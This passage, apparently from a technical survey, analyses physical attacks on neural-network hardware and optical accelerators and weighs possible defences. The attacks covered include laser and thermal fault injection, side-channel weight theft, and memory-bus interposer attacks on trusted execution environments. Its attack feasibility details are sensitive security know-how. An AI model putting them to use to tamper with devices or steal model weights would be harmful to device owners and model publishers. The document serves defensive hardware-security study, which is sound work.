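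A laser pulse frees electrons in the silicon of a transistor, and the extra current can make the transistor switch when it shouldn't. *DeepLaser* (2018), by Breier, Hou and colleagues, was the first practical test of this attack on neural-network code, after earlier work had only simulated it in software. The team aimed a laser at a microcontroller while it computed the nonlinear functions between layers, found which faults the laser could cause, and used them to design an attack on a network that recognises handwritten digits.

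Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, report that an attacker might have to disturb up to 40% of the neurons in the last hidden layer to make a network get half its answers wrong. Attacking the weights is more efficient. In a simulation they describe, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, although the simulated attacker had searched for the most damaging bits in advance.

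Dumont and colleagues tested whether a real laser can change a chosen bit. They opened a microcontroller from the back and aimed an infrared laser at its flash memory, where small devices keep their weights. Each pulse lasted 200 nanoseconds and arrived just as the chip read a 32-bit word. As the team moved the spot sideways across the memory, one bit after another changed from 0 to 1, but they could not change a 1 to a 0. The stored data stayed intact, and only the copy the chip read was wrong. Setting the first bit of an 8-bit signed weight of 5 (00000101) would change it to −123.

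The spot was 15 micrometres wide, far larger than a transistor, but still precise enough because of how the memory is laid out. If the 32 bits are evenly spaced across the 1,400 micrometres that the team scanned, each has a strip about 44 micrometres wide. The earlier comparison between a laser spot and the 80 transistors beneath it therefore overstates how hard it is to attack at least some electronic memories.

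Dumont and colleagues used test words instead of real weights. According to the review of earlier attacks in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), others have since changed several weights in this way as a microcontroller loaded them, which made its network misclassify inputs. The review also describes an attack in which a laser made the processor of an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board, skip instructions. That attack took 5 to 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more neurons.

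*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes how research on electronic accelerators has moved from simulations to prototypes on reprogrammable chips and then to finished products. It applies electromagnetic pulses to the same commercial accelerator whose weights the cold-boot attack recovered from the host computer. Research on optical accelerators is mostly still limited to simulations.

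The same is true of some analog electronic chips. In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated a laser aimed at an array of resistive memory cells. The light added to the cells' own current, which let the simulated attacker change targeted weights by about 143%. By comparing normal and disturbed outputs, the attacker could also infer the weights with up to 99.7% accuracy.

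### Adding half a turn of phase

Adding 180° to an MZI's phase θ exchanges the amounts of light that leave by its two outputs. An MZI set to θ = 60° should send 0.25 of the light to the upper output. With the extra 180° it sends

sin²(240°/2) = 0.75.

The resulting error depends on the MZI's setting. An MZI set to 0° or 180° sends all of its light to the wrong output. One set to 90° still splits the light evenly, but the waves leave with the wrong phases, and later MZIs can convert these phase errors into power errors.

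In the earlier two-beam example, the 60° MZI halves the amplitude of one beam. Adding 180° makes it pass 0.87 of the amplitude, a quarter of a wave out of step with the other beam. All four entries of the matrix then have a magnitude of 0.66. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same output powers, so a detector that measures only power can no longer distinguish them.

The heating formula from earlier gives the temperature rise that an attacker needs over a length L of one arm:

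ΔT = λ / (2 × L × 0.00019).

For 100 micrometres of silicon and light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the required temperature difference is about 41 °C. Some engineers use a slightly lower coefficient, 0.00018 per °C, which gives 43 °C. Many chips get that warm in normal use, but here one arm has to be 41 °C warmer than the other.

The effect depends on the temperature rise multiplied by the heated length, so a very small laser spot is a disadvantage. Heating only 10 micrometres of the arm would take a rise of about 410 °C. Heating only 1.5 micrometres, the smallest spot on Dumont and colleagues' laser bench, would take a rise of about 2,700 °C, and silicon melts at 1,414 °C. Heat spreads beyond the spot, which helps the attacker until it reaches the other arm. The best beam is probably tens of micrometres long and narrow enough to warm only one arm, which should be feasible on an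 element of 40 by 200 micrometres.

The laser doesn't have to be very powerful either. In the earlier heater example, 20 milliwatts produced a shift of 180°. A continuous beam of 200 milliwatts would do the same if a tenth of its power turned into heat in the right place.

Timing an attack with heat is easier than timing the flash memory attack, where the pulse had to arrive as the chip read the word. An attacker can warm a waveguide before the computation starts and keep it warm until the end. But silicon heaters typically take microseconds to warm up or cool down. On a machine that reloads its mesh faster than that, an attacker using heat couldn't disturb one round without also disturbing the next.

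### The optical switch at Osaka

Nishida and colleagues measured the effect of heat on a silicon chip with an optical switch, which is essentially the second half of an MZI. Two beams of equal power P₀ enter a coupler, and a diode on one waveguide sets the phase difference φ between them. The powers at the two outputs are

P₀(1 − sin φ) and P₀(1 + sin φ).

By varying the voltage on the diode, the team moved all the light from one output to the other. They then used a small heater near the coupler, built in for fine adjustments, as an attacker might. This inverted the switch, so voltages that had sent the light to the first output now sent it to the second, and vice versa. The inversion follows from the formula, because adding 180° to φ changes the sign of sin φ at every setting.

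The measurement is good evidence that heat at a single point can completely reverse an optical element. It's weaker evidence for an attack, since the team assumed that the attacker controls a built-in heater, and someone who can control an accelerator's heaters electrically can already set its weights.

An attacker without that control would need another source of heat. *SecONN* suggests thermal laser stimulation, which engineers use to warm small parts of a chip, but the team did not try it on the switch. The laser attack was therefore an inference in 2024, before Nishida and colleagues made it the main threat in *PrometheusFree*. Hasegawa and colleagues later took measurements using a laser outside the chip, and their results make the attack credible for one element, though not yet for a running accelerator.

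### One fault in a simulated network

The Osaka group simulated an accelerator with a 16 × 16 mesh to find out how phase errors affect a network's answers. The accelerator ran a three-layer network that classified 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The simulation rounded the signals and weights to 4 bits and added random noise. Without an attack, the network classified 97.8% of the digits correctly.

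The simulated attacker added 180° to a single phase shifter. In one example, this made the network classify a 5 as a 7. Accuracy fell to 93.8% on average for single faults at random places, and to 2.5% for the worst fault. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the worst fault must have consistently moved most digits to the wrong class.

Very damaging faults must be rare, because the average loss is only 4 percentage points and the worst is 95.3. Even if every other fault did no harm, at most about one in 24 could be as bad as the worst. An attacker who heats a random spot will therefore usually achieve little.

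Finding a weak spot may not be very hard, though. A 16 × 16 design has 240 MZIs in its two meshes, and each MZI has two phase shifters. Someone with the device on a laser bench could try all 480 phase shifters and watch how the output changes, while someone who already has the weights could search in a simulation. The weak spot should be in a similar place on every device that runs the same model, since calibration makes the chips implement the same matrices. The attacker might need to adjust the laser power for each device.

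A single fault can do so much damage partly because the accelerator reuses its mesh. The digit network takes 945 rounds on a 16 × 16 mesh, with new weights in each round, so a phase shifter that stays warm throughout could disturb all 945. By contrast, a pulse aimed at flash memory disturbs one word as the chip reads it.

This doesn't make optical networks more fragile than electronic ones. The 13 bit flips mentioned earlier ruined a much larger network on a harder task.

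### Detecting the fault with a checksum

*SecONN* also presents a way to detect the attack while the network runs. The method divides the ten outputs into two halves and trains the network so that their totals are nearly equal. A digital chip subtracts one total from the other after each answer and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

For example, suppose the network recognises a 5 and gives it a score of 0.8. If the other four scores in that half, including the score for 7, are 0, the five scores in the opposite half might be 0.16 each, which also add up to 0.8. A fault that lowers the score for 5 to 0.3 and raises the score for 7 to 0.9 makes the totals 1.2 and 0.8, and the difference of 0.4 reveals the attack. But if the fault moves the whole 0.8 from 5 to 7, the totals still match and the wrong answer raises no alarm.

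Nishida and colleagues reduce this problem by sending the same inputs through the mesh at two more wavelengths, 1,500 and 1,600 nanometres. A phase shift is roughly inversely proportional to the wavelength, so the mesh applies a slightly different matrix at each wavelength. The table shows the effect on the MZI set to 60°.

| Wavelength | Normal phase | Normal share at the upper output | Phase under attack | Share under attack |
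|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 nm | 62° | 0.27 | 248° | 0.69 |
| 1,550 nm | 60° | 0.25 | 240° | 0.75 |
| 1,600 nm | 58° | 0.24 | 233° | 0.80 |

The attack makes the spread between the wavelengths about four times as wide, so a fault that leaves the totals balanced at 1,550 nanometres is likely to unbalance them at another wavelength. The network takes its answer only from the light at 1,550 nanometres and uses the other two wavelengths for the check, so the check doesn't slow it down.

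The team tested shifts of 90°, 180° and 270° in every phase shifter, with 10,000 test images. The detector flagged 88.7% of the wrong answers caused by the attack on average, and 60.3% in the worst case. The basic checksum, which uses only one wavelength, flagged 86.6% and 59.7%, so the two extra wavelengths caught about a sixth of the errors it missed on average. They would presumably need their own light sources and a way to separate the outputs, which is a lot of hardware for a gain of two percentage points.

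The checksum didn't reduce the network's accuracy, but it does raise false alarms. The team set the threshold so that 5% of inputs trigger an alarm when there is no attack. At that rate, a camera that runs its network ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. These false alarms, about five in every 100 answers, would outnumber the extra errors caused by an average 180° fault, which come to only about four. The camera couldn't shut down at each alarm, so it would have to count alarms and react when they became more frequent. That could take too long if the attacker needs only one wrong answer.

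The simulation also leaves out manufacturing variations and assumes that the couplers work equally well at all three wavelengths. On a real chip, the normal difference between the totals at 1,500 and 1,600 nanometres might vary from device to device. The maker could measure it for each device, but this would add a calibration step.

### What test signals cost

Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues had proposed a more direct check. The device sends known signals through the optics at startup and stores the outputs. It later repeats the test and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much from the stored ones. In their simulations for *SerIOS*, this method detected every randomly inserted Trojan, and a check took about 200 nanoseconds.

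Nishida and colleagues object that such tests can be slow. Each test signal checks one column of the matrix, so fully checking an N × N mesh takes N signals. They compare this number with the number of rounds the mesh takes to run the digit network.

| Mesh size | Rounds for the three layers | Total | Test signals | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 800 + 136 + 9 | 945 | 16 | 1.7% |
| 64 × 64 | 52 + 10 + 3 | 65 | 64 | 98% |

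A larger mesh needs more test signals and runs the network in fewer rounds, so the relative overhead of testing rises quickly with mesh size. Testing with pictures instead would add even more overhead, because the device would have to classify at least ten test digits, one from each class, for every real one. Each real classification would then take at least 11 times as long.

The 98% depends heavily on the size of the network. A network with 10 million weights would take at least 2,442 rounds on a 64 × 64 mesh, so the same 64 test signals would add no more than 2.6%. The calculation also assumes a full test before every picture, because the attacker might disturb every picture. Testing once every 100 pictures would also catch an attacker who does that and would add about 1%, but up to 100 wrong answers could get through first.

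A shorter test could also use random signals. Let D be the difference between the mesh's intended and actual matrices, and suppose it has a non-zero entry in row i and column j. The device switches each input on or off at random. For any setting of the other inputs, at most one of the two choices for input j can cancel the error at output i exactly. Each random signal therefore produces an error at least half the time, and the chance that ten signals all produce none is less than one in 1,000. Noise could hide a small error, but a shift of 180° usually makes a large one. On the 64 × 64 mesh, ten signals would add an overhead of 15% instead of 98%, even for the small digit network.

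### Heat from a neighbouring circuit

A laser attack lasts only while the beam is on. Someone who steals a camera, attacks it on a bench and puts it back leaves no fault behind, unless they have damaged the chip. To corrupt a device in normal use, the attacker needs a heat source that stays with the device, such as the self-heating circuit block described earlier.

This unwanted heating, known as thermal crosstalk, affects a balanced MZI only through the temperature difference between its two arms. Suppose a busy circuit makes the temperature change steadily by 10 °C across 200 micrometres of the optical chip. Two arms 20 micrometres apart then differ by 1 °C, which adds about 4.4° of phase difference over 100 micrometres of arm length. The MZI set to 60° then sends 0.28 of the light to its upper output instead of 0.25.

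Reaching 180° this way would take a slope about 40 times steeper, which a circuit at any distance from the optics is unlikely to produce. A neighbouring circuit will usually cause small errors in many MZIs at once rather than one large one. *SecONN* covers only a large error in one place, so its figures don't predict the effect of thermal crosstalk.

Small errors across a whole chip can matter more than their size suggests, because they build up as light passes from one MZI to the next. The heat that causes them is also easier to detect than a local laser attack, since a nearby temperature sensor should register a circuit hot enough to disturb the optics. The operator might still blame the heat on a demanding but legitimate program.

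### Trojans in microring accelerators

Microrings are far more sensitive to heat than MZIs. With the figures used earlier, a resonance 0.1 nanometres wide moves by about 0.07 nanometres for each 1 °C. For an ideal ring that starts exactly on resonance, warming by 1 °C reduces the share of light at the drop port from 1 to

1 / (1 + (2 × 0.07 / 0.1)²) ≈ 0.34.

A hardware Trojan in the rings' tuning circuits could therefore do a lot of damage with a small adjustment.

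Afifi and colleagues found in *SafeLight* that, with a tenth of the rings under attack, the largest loss of accuracy ranged from 7.49% to 80.46%, depending on the image-recognition network. A chip that seems safe with one model could therefore fail badly with another. The best defence they propose effectively recovered the lost accuracy.

In a 64 × 64 grid with one ring for each weight, a tenth of the rings would be about 410, so a thief with one or two laser beams couldn't reproduce the attack from outside. A Trojan in a shared tuning circuit might, so the result mainly points to a risk from suppliers and factories.

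### Control loops that correct the heat

Optical chips drift even when nobody attacks them, and some designs correct this automatically. *SerIOS* includes a control unit that adjusts the optical elements in order, raising each one's setting in small steps (0.1 °C for a heater, for example) until the light at an output reaches the required level. It can repeat the procedure when conditions change.

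Such a loop could cancel a steady laser attack. If the beam adds 180° to a phase shifter that should be at 60°, the loop can raise the heater's contribution to 240°. The total is then 420°, which has the same effect as 60° because phase repeats every 360°, so the answers become correct again while the laser is still on.

But the attacker can then switch the laser off. The heater still supplies 240°, so the MZI is again wrong by 180° until the loop responds. By switching the beam on and off faster than the loop can respond, the attacker could keep the phase wrong much of the time. A loop that runs only when the device starts does not correct for heat that arrives later. If the heat is present at the start, the stored reference values include its effect. *SerIOS* isolates the optics from neighbouring circuits while it records these values, which helps against heat from those circuits but not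 from a laser.

The Osaka simulation has no control loop. A real accelerator could recover from the simulated attack within milliseconds or not at all, depending on the speed of its control loop.

### From a simulated fault to a running accelerator

The simulated attacker can also reach any phase shifter, whereas a real one has to get a beam to it through the package. In Dumont and colleagues' experiment, a few scraps of leftover plastic blocked the laser from part of the memory. An optical accelerator may have a control chip on top of the optical one, a heat sink underneath and optical fibres attached at the edge. The attacker has to clear a path for the beam while keeping all of these working, because the accelerator must still run for the attack to corrupt its computation. Opening an ordinary microcontroller is probably easier.

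The simulated network's small size is another reason for caution. It has about 235,000 weights and recognizes handwritten digits, which is an easy task. A larger network might tolerate a single fault better, as the Arduino attack's weaker results on networks with more neurons suggest. It might also be disrupted more, because light would pass through the same faulty element in many more rounds. Results from one small network aren't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

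The restriction to a single fault probably understates how strong the attack could be. Dumont and colleagues used two independent laser spots at once to set two bits in the same word. With two spots on an optical chip, an attacker could try pairs of phase shifters. The 480 phase shifters in the 16 × 16 design form 114,960 pairs, which would give the attacker many more chances to find a damaging combination, or one that keeps the checksum balanced.

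Nishida and colleagues assume an attacker who wants random errors, for instance to make a self-driving car crash, rather than a specific wrong answer. Their example of a 5 that became a 7 is a single image, and they did not test whether the same fault would turn other 5s into 7s while leaving other digits correct.

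## Which protections carry over to optical accelerators

Most protections for AI accelerators began on cryptographic chips, which handle short, exact binary numbers. An optical accelerator also has memory, converters and control logic, and protections work in those parts much as they do on any other chip. It is less clear whether they work once a weight has become a voltage or a phase. Apart from the fault detectors in the earlier simulations, no one appears to have tried these protections on an optical accelerator, so the judgements about optics in this section are inferences.

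### Shuffling

Correlation power analysis needs each weight to appear at the same moment in every trace. A processor that adds up 16 products gets the same total in any order, so it can randomize the order to vary when each weight appears.

*PermuteV* shuffles the order of steps with a small circuit added to Ibex, an open-source processor core. Shuffling a thousand steps completely would take a lot of hardware, so the circuit picks a random starting point and then shuffles within blocks of four or eight steps. With blocks of four and a starting point of step 3, it might run steps 5, 3, 6 and 4, then 8, 10, 7 and 9. The version with blocks of four needs 4.12% more logic than the system without the circuit, and neither version is noticeably slower.

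An attacker needed between 22 and about 1,100 traces for each weight on the ordinary core. On the protected core, an attacker who worked through 16 weights in sequence recovered only the first, even with a million traces. An attacker who already knew all the earlier weights recovered ten of the 16 with blocks of four and four with blocks of eight. The recovered weights always included the last one, because the final total is the same in any order. The test covered a single sum of products rather than a whole network, but longer sums, which are normal in real networks, were harder to attack.

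According to *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021), an attacker needs about N² times as many traces if a computation can happen at any of N moments.

A mesh of MZIs does all its multiplications at once, so there is no order to shuffle inside it, but the device can still shuffle the rounds. The earlier layer with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs takes 128 rounds on a 64 × 64 mesh, and the digital adders can combine the partial results in any order. By the N² rule, shuffling the rounds would multiply the number of traces needed by 128², or 16,384. It would add very little overhead, since the mesh has to load new weights in every round anyway.

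That figure assumes the attacker can't tell the rounds apart. But total heater power differs between blocks of weights and is nearly the same each time a given block loads. An attacker who can measure this total could use it to identify each round and put the recordings back in order.

### Double Strike

Attackers have already undone one random defence in this way. MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on neural networks' tolerance for approximate arithmetic. It divides an image's pixels into important and unimportant ones, and randomly skips some of the unimportant ones in the first layer. This misaligns the traces and hides from the attacker which products went into each sum.

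*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip takes a different path through its program for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that it processes, and one that it skips. Each path leaves a pattern of a different length and shape in the power trace. The attacker finds these patterns, cuts out the segments for the important pixels, and joins them. The resulting traces line up again, so ordinary correlation power analysis works on them.

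The team targeted 35 weights in a small network on a microcontroller, using 50,000 traces.

| | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| MACPruning on, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 |
| MACPruning on, traces cut and rejoined | 24 of 25 |

The attack also recovered the ten unimportant weights, because the processor leaked information about each of them during the following step. The team assumed conditions favourable to the attacker, who already knew the earlier weights in each sum. They also had to write their own version of MACPruning because the original code wasn't public.

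A programmer could remove the paths that leak information, but Casalino and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough. The defence never skips the important weights and always processes them in the same order, so it gives the least protection to the weights most worth stealing.

An optical accelerator could skip a pixel by sending no light into its channel, but this wouldn't reduce the heater leak, because the heaters hold the same weights whether or not light passes through them. An attacker can average away the natural random noise of analog hardware, so it isn't a substitute for a designed defence.

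### Swapping weights on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues' defence for the Edge TPU changes the weights. They train two or more versions of each protected layer at the same time, with a penalty for versions that are too similar. During training, the computer picks one version of each layer at random for every batch of examples, so the model learns to work with any combination. When the model runs, the device picks a new combination for each input. The defence needs no change to the chip or its built-in software, so a developer can use it on devices already on sale.

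The Edge TPU can't run an instruction such as "if the random number is 1, use version B". For some layers, it has to compute the result with every version, multiply the unwanted results by 0 and add everything up, which makes the defence slow. On EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, using three versions of the first two layers increased the running time from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, a factor of 3.17. The model grew by only 4%, and its accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

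To measure the leak, the team recorded some traces with one fixed input and others with random inputs. The score is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average of each set of traces, s² its variance and n the number of traces. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Changing the weights at random leaves the difference between the averages alone but increases the variances, so the score falls.

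In a small digit-recognition network, two versions reduced the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. Since the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, an attacker would need about 9.5 times as many traces, or (312/101)², to see the leak as clearly. The first layer's score barely fell, from 155 to 152, because most of its leak comes from the inputs. In EfficientNet, the same calculation gives factors of about 12 for the first layer and 4 for the second.

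With eight very different versions, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, though the peak stayed slightly above it. That test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, which by itself lowers a score by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An owner who records for a year has far more than 100,000 traces. The team measured only leak scores and did not try to steal the weights.

This defence suits optical accelerators better than most defences do. The maker could calculate the phase settings for every version in advance, and the controller could choose which set to load. Each version is an ordinary set of weights, so the mesh needs no extra precision. Kurian and colleagues expect lower overheads on hardware that can follow conditional instructions, which an optical accelerator's digital controller can presumably do. A mesh that reloads in every round would mainly need extra storage. A small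 mesh that normally keeps its weights in place would have to reset its phases each time the version changed.

### Masking with exact numbers

Masking splits a secret value into random shares. Suppose a chip works with the numbers 0 to 15 and wraps round to 0 after 15. To hide the number 5, it picks a random share, say 12, and makes the other share 9, because 12 + 9 = 21, which wraps round to 5. Either share alone could belong to any secret number. To multiply the secret by 3, the chip multiplies each share separately and gets 4 and 11, which add up to 15.

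The nonlinear step between layers is harder to protect because it depends on whether a number is negative, which can't be determined from either share alone. Lee and colleagues explain that designers therefore either switch to bitwise shares, which split each bit, for this step or use them throughout. Bitwise shares make addition and multiplication use much more energy. In one design they review, splitting each bit into three shares in the multiplying circuits increased the accelerator's energy use by a factor of 37.9. After a redesign that allowed only powers of two as weights, the accelerator used 5.5 times as much energy as an unprotected one and took up 64% more area.

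Dubey and colleagues masked a whole network whose weights were all +1 or −1. The masked design's combined area and delay was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected design, depending on the adder. It resisted a standard power attack over millions of traces. A stronger attack combines measurements of the two shares. With shuffling added, the design resisted this attack for at least 3 million traces.

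The digital part of an optical accelerator could use the same methods, including in the adders that combine partial results. Lee and colleagues call it an open question whether such protections can work in analog in-memory chips without making the signal too noisy to use. Optical meshes have the same problem.

### Masking the input of an optical mesh (inferred)

Matrix multiplication is linear, so a device could add a random mask r to its input x, run the mesh twice, and subtract:

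W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

The earlier matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). If x = (1, 0) and r = (3, 5), the first run has the input x + r = (4, 5) and gives (4.25, 4.75). The second has the input r = (3, 5) and gives (3.5, 4.5). The difference is (0.75, 0.25), which is the correct answer for x, and the mesh never received x by itself.

Digital shares wrap round, but the amplitude of light doesn't, so the sum of a value and its mask can reveal something about the value. If a value x and its mask r both lie between 0 and 1, a sum of 1.9 means that x is at least 0.9. A larger mask hides more. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 8, any sum between 1 and 8 is compatible with every possible x, and the sum falls outside that range one time in eight.

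A mask eight times larger than the signal reduces precision by about three bits, because the mesh now has to handle values up to 9 with the same number of distinguishable levels. A 4-bit device has 16 levels, which would leave fewer than two for the signal. *SecONN* assumes 4-bit signals, so such a device would not be precise enough to use this mask. Lightelligence's PACE has about 195 levels, which would leave about 22. Subtracting two noisy results increases the noise by √2, which reduces this to about 15 levels, or roughly 4 bits.

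The maker could calculate Wr in advance to avoid the second run, but this would make the errors worse. When both runs use the same slightly wrong matrix, the error in Wr cancels. It doesn't cancel if the stored answer comes from the correct matrix, so if the mesh's weights are 3% off, the leftover error can reach 3% of the mask, which is 24% of the signal.

Even a large mask only delays an attacker who can repeat the input. If the mask r is spread between 0 and 8, the average of x + r is x + 4, so the attacker can average many runs and subtract 4. The mask's standard deviation is 2.3, so about 530 repetitions would reveal x to within about 0.1. Someone who recorded both runs of one computation could subtract one from the other. Optical masking therefore gives some protection to an input that appears once, such as a medical scan, but little against an owner who chooses the inputs.

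### Masking the weights (inferred)

To hide the weight matrix W, the device would split it into two random matrices, A and B, that add up to W, and compute Ax + Bx. The mask works only if A and B are new each time, so the device has to reset the mesh for every run. Meyer and colleagues' machine takes 62 milliseconds to update all its weights, so two updates per run would limit it to about eight runs a second, even without counting the time to multiply.

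On a mesh of MZIs, the device would also have to factorise both matrices each time, which is slow on an ordinary processor. Large random shares would reduce precision too, because passive optics can't amplify, so the designer would have to scale both matrices down.

Lee and colleagues describe a lower-overhead arrangement for in-memory chips. The accelerator permanently stores one share of the secret, while a secure processor multiplies by the other share and combines the results, so a thief who reads the accelerator gets only half of the secret. On an optical machine, however, the secure processor would have to do as many multiplications as the optics, which would remove most of the reason for buying an optical accelerator.

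Another method in the same review stores the weights in a secret order. An optical device could do this without losing precision, by swapping columns of the matrix and sending the inputs to the corresponding channels. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to arrange 64 columns, but an attacker who controls the inputs could find a fixed arrangement in 64 steps by sending in one input at a time and watching which channel lights up.

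### Steady power and metal shields

Some electronic chips use balanced circuits, in which the same number of bits switch whatever the data. Mohammadi and colleagues list extra area and delay as the costs. Heaters offer a simpler version of the idea (again an inference). Instead of one heater, an MZI could have one on each arm, with powers P₁ and P₂ that always add up to 20 milliwatts. In the earlier example, 20 milliwatts shifts the phase by 180°, so the phase difference is

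θ = 180° × (P₁ − P₂) / 20 milliwatts.

This covers every setting from −180° to 180°, and the total heater power never changes. If the phases are spread evenly over a full turn, a single heater would also average 20 milliwatts, so the balanced pair uses no more power, but it needs twice as many heaters and wires. It would hide the settings from someone who measures the main supply or tries to identify shuffled rounds by their total heater power, but not from anyone who can probe the individual wires. The converters would need their own protection.

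Metal enclosures and absorbing materials can reduce radio emissions from the electronics, and filters can smooth the power supply. Mohammadi and colleagues report that these protections add little delay but are expensive. They work equally well on optical and electronic machines, because the leaked signals come from the same kinds of transistors and wires.

### What encryption and attestation prove

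Memory encryption scrambles data before it leaves the processor and unscrambles it on the way back, so someone who copies the memory chip can't read the data. This would stop the $10 cold-boot attack on the Intel stick's host. But Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that addresses can still cross the bus in readable form, which reveals when a program uses each part of its memory. For a neural network, this pattern can reveal the number and size of the layers.

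Encryption alone also doesn't prevent changes to data. A device needs an authentication code to detect altered data, and a further check to detect an old copy put back in its place. Encryption and these checks take time and circuitry, and the overhead rises with the speed of the memory.

In attestation, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. A remote computer compares the result with a list of approved software before sending any secrets. A valid signature shows that someone with an approved key signed the statement, but not where the machine is or whether anyone has attached a probe to it.

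For an optical accelerator, the signature would cover even less. The controller could sign a digest of the phase settings in its memory, but a laser can change the actual phases without changing the stored settings. A fingerprint from an optical PUF could show that the chip is the original, but not that every weight is correct.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, the protected areas of server processors. In each one, the attacker puts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket.

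| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Less than $50 | Redirects memory addresses, so that the attacker can read and change protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records encrypted data to recover a signing key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | The same, on newer servers |

The Hacker News (2025) reports the costs of the first two. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. SecurityWeek says those who might have such access include a dishonest cloud employee, a technician, the police and someone who tampers with memory modules during shipping.

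*TEE.fail* is the most serious of the three because it works on current hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas an earlier estimate put the cost of this kind of equipment at $170,000. Their board can monitor only one memory channel, so the attacker also has to modify the operating system to place the target data on that channel. This is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because these protected areas are supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system.

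The attack works because Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted block. To sign a statement, the processor chooses a secret one-time number k and handles it a few bits at a time, looking up each group in a table. The attacker records what each table entry looks like in encrypted form, then watches which entries the processor uses. This reveals k without breaking the encryption. The permanent signing key d follows from the signature, in which r and s are public and h is a digest of the statement:

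s = (h + r × d) / k, so d = (s × k − h) / r.

The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large number, as in masking. A single signature is enough.

With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false statement on any computer. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in a different machine as their own, then ran AI software without any protection while the checks still passed. A publisher who released weights to such a machine would be giving them to the attacker.

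Reports differ on how long TEE.fail takes. Schneier (2025) quotes three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, gives about 15 minutes. Either would fit within an ordinary service visit.

### The vendors' replies

Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by saying that, when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. It pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that helps against redirected addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a processor update can't fix the encryption.

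AMD considers the attacks out of scope too. It says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), on Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates against a different attack that also requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. That attack targeted firmware, which is much easier to change than a memory encryption circuit.

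The vendors' position is reasonable for a data centre, where the operator guards the building, but poorly suited to a server in a shop. Some users of these systems now check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors in known places. Both remedies rely on a physically secured site, so they can't help a device meant to operate outside one.

An optical accelerator in a server depends on the same host processor and memory, so it has these weaknesses too. Stacking the memory in the processor's package would remove the socket.

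### Alarms and sealed boxes

Some chips carry sensors that detect tampering. Lee and colleagues describe a small cipher circuit that repeatedly encrypts and decrypts the same data. If the data doesn't return to its original value, something has disturbed the chip. The circuit takes 5.9% more area, and in tests it detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches. It can't detect a precise fault elsewhere on the chip, such as one caused by a laser warming a single waveguide. An optical accelerator also needs a check on the light, such as the checksum detector described earlier.

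A tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds the whole circuit with a web of fine wires, often set in resin. A battery-powered monitor measures the wires continuously. Drilling, cutting or peeling the enclosure breaks or short-circuits some of the wires, and the monitor then erases the keys. Payment terminals and the modules that store banks' keys use this kind of protection.

An enclosure around an optical accelerator would block the laser as well as the probe. If heaters set the weights, the monitor could also erase them from the optics almost at once by cutting the heaters' power, since the phases fade within microseconds. This would not work for weights stored in phase-change materials, which persist without power.

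Cooling is the main difficulty, because a sealed box has no vents. If heat of power P has to pass through a layer of resin with thickness L, area A and thermal conductivity k, the temperature difference across the layer is

ΔT = P × L / (k × A).

To shed its heat through a layer of ordinary resin 3 millimetres thick and 10 centimetres square, with a thermal conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per °C, a 3-watt electronic edge chip would need a temperature difference of only 3 °C across the layer. Lightmatter's 78-watt processor would need 78 °C, which is impractical when added to the temperature of a warm room. A resin that conducts heat about three times as well would reduce this to 23 °C. But if an optical chip warmed by 23 °C between idling and full load, the resonance of the microrings described earlier would shift by 1.6 nanometres, 16 times its width, and the chip's control circuits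 would have to correct for that.

Repairs are also difficult, because opening the box sets off the alarm and the device then needs new keys from its maker, which may be impossible at a site without a connection. Lasers wear out, so an engineer might prefer to keep the laser outside and bring the light in through a fibre. But the fibre needs a gap in the web of wires, and an attacker can use it to send in other light and study the reflections. Filters can block other wavelengths, but not the one the machine uses. Putting the laser inside removes the gap, but makes the box hotter and hard to service.

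### Proximity, possession and opening

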